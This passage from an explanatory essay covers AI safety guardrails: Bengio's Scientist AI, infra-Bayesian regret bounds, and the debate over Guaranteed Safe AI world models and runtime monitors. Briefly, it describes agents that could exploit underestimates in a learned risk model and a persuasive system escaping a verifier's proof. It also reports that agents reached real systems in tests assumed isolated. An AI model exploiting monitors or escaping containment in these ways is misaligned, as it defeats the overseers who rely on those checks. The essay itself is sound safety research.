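In the experiment, the guardrail had the correct list of theories and an exact posterior, but neither is available in the open world. Bengio and colleagues list both gaps as open problems. They suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior, but an agent might then learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates, as planners do with other learned models. They also hope to derive bounds from partial explanations, much as a cautious person can think of ways something could go wrong without having a complete theory of the world.

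Bengio later developed this plan under the name Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Bengio and others, proposes a system that explains observations and answers questions with stated uncertainty but has no goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail for other AI agents.

### Infra-Bayesianism

A Bayesian agent can go badly wrong if none of its candidate theories is true, and a complete theory of the world would be larger than any agent within that world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 partly to address this problem. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. A hypothesis is true if the real process stays within its set. The agent chooses the action with the best expected result under the least favourable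 distribution in the set.

Robust planning with an interval model uses the same rule, but the planner there receives its intervals in advance. An infra-Bayesian agent has to learn which set is right while it acts. Researchers measure how well it does this by its regret, which is the reward it misses by not knowing the right set from the start. For an agent that chooses repeatedly among actions, let K(a) be the true set for action a. The best reward per round that the agent could guarantee if it knew the sets is

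V = maxₐ min_μ E_μ[r], with the minimum over all μ in K(a),

and the regret after T rounds is T × V minus the total reward.

Suppose one tool sends files with a success rate that may vary between 60 and 90 percent, and another with a rate that may vary between 40 and 100 percent. V is 0.6, so the target for 1,000 files is 600. An agent that sends 700 with the first tool exceeds the target, even if the second would have sent all 1,000.

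*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives a learning algorithm called IUCB for imprecise bandit problems and proves upper bounds on its regret. It also proves lower bounds, which limit how much any other algorithm could improve on IUCB. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to a much wider class of problems, including ones in which actions change the state.

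One family of hypotheses in the 2025 paper shows how little a model can contain. For each state, the hypothesis recommends one action and claims only that

E[r + f(s')] ≥ c,

where r is the immediate reward, f(s') is a value between 0 and 1 for the next state, and c is a constant. In words, the recommended action does at least this well on average. For every other action, the hypothesis allows any distribution whatever. The modeller needs neither a list of outcomes nor their separate probabilities, only a floor under one average.

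Low regret is a weak guarantee when even one disaster is unacceptable. The agent learns by acting, and its total regret can be low even if a few early rounds go very badly. Bengio and colleagues aim for bounds that don't depend on harmful exploration, but these bounds require the true theory to be among the candidate theories.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) is experimental, and its title states the result. An agent that plans for the worst case should do better in the worst case, so measuring how much average performance it gives up would be a more informative test. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses the separate question of whether agents can compute such policies quickly enough.

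### Can anyone model the open world?

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI doubt that anyone can write or learn an adequate world model outside closed, well-understood systems. In the comments on the online essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one commenter called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be informative enough to be useful. Another largely agreed but thought the plan was worth keeping for software security.

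A commenter on the same essay, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A verifier would need a set that contains every way a person might respond to a message.

If the outcome set includes everything a persuasive message might lead someone to do, hardly any message passes the safety check. But if the modeller limits the set to what people normally do, the proof no longer covers a system that is unusually good at persuasion. Learning the set from data doesn't help, because no sample can prove that the set is complete.

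Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can and should include uncertainty about itself, so that a less reliable model leads to a weaker guarantee. This works only if someone can bound the probability that the model is wrong, including the probability that it omits an outcome.

They also argue that the objection applies to every approach to AI safety, because each one rests on beliefs about the world that may be false, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they can still be false. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents had reached real systems that year during tests whose designs excluded that outcome by assuming the agents were isolated.

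Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans against human interests would have to predict the world reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such a system needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might propose. The system's world model may also be inside a neural network that nobody can inspect, which is level 1 on the paper's scale. Dalrymple and colleagues also observe that the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well, so a world model may be easier to inspect than the AI system itself. However, the critics' objection is that the open world has no complete rulebook like the one for chess.

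One commenter approves of monitoring AI systems while they run, but says it would be pointless if safety were really guaranteed. This seems mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and a monitor can detect signs that it isn't. Dalrymple and colleagues want such a monitor, along with a backup controller to take over, since just switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be dangerous. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues, so the model has to cover a shorter period. These measures depend on the warning coming while a safe action is still available.
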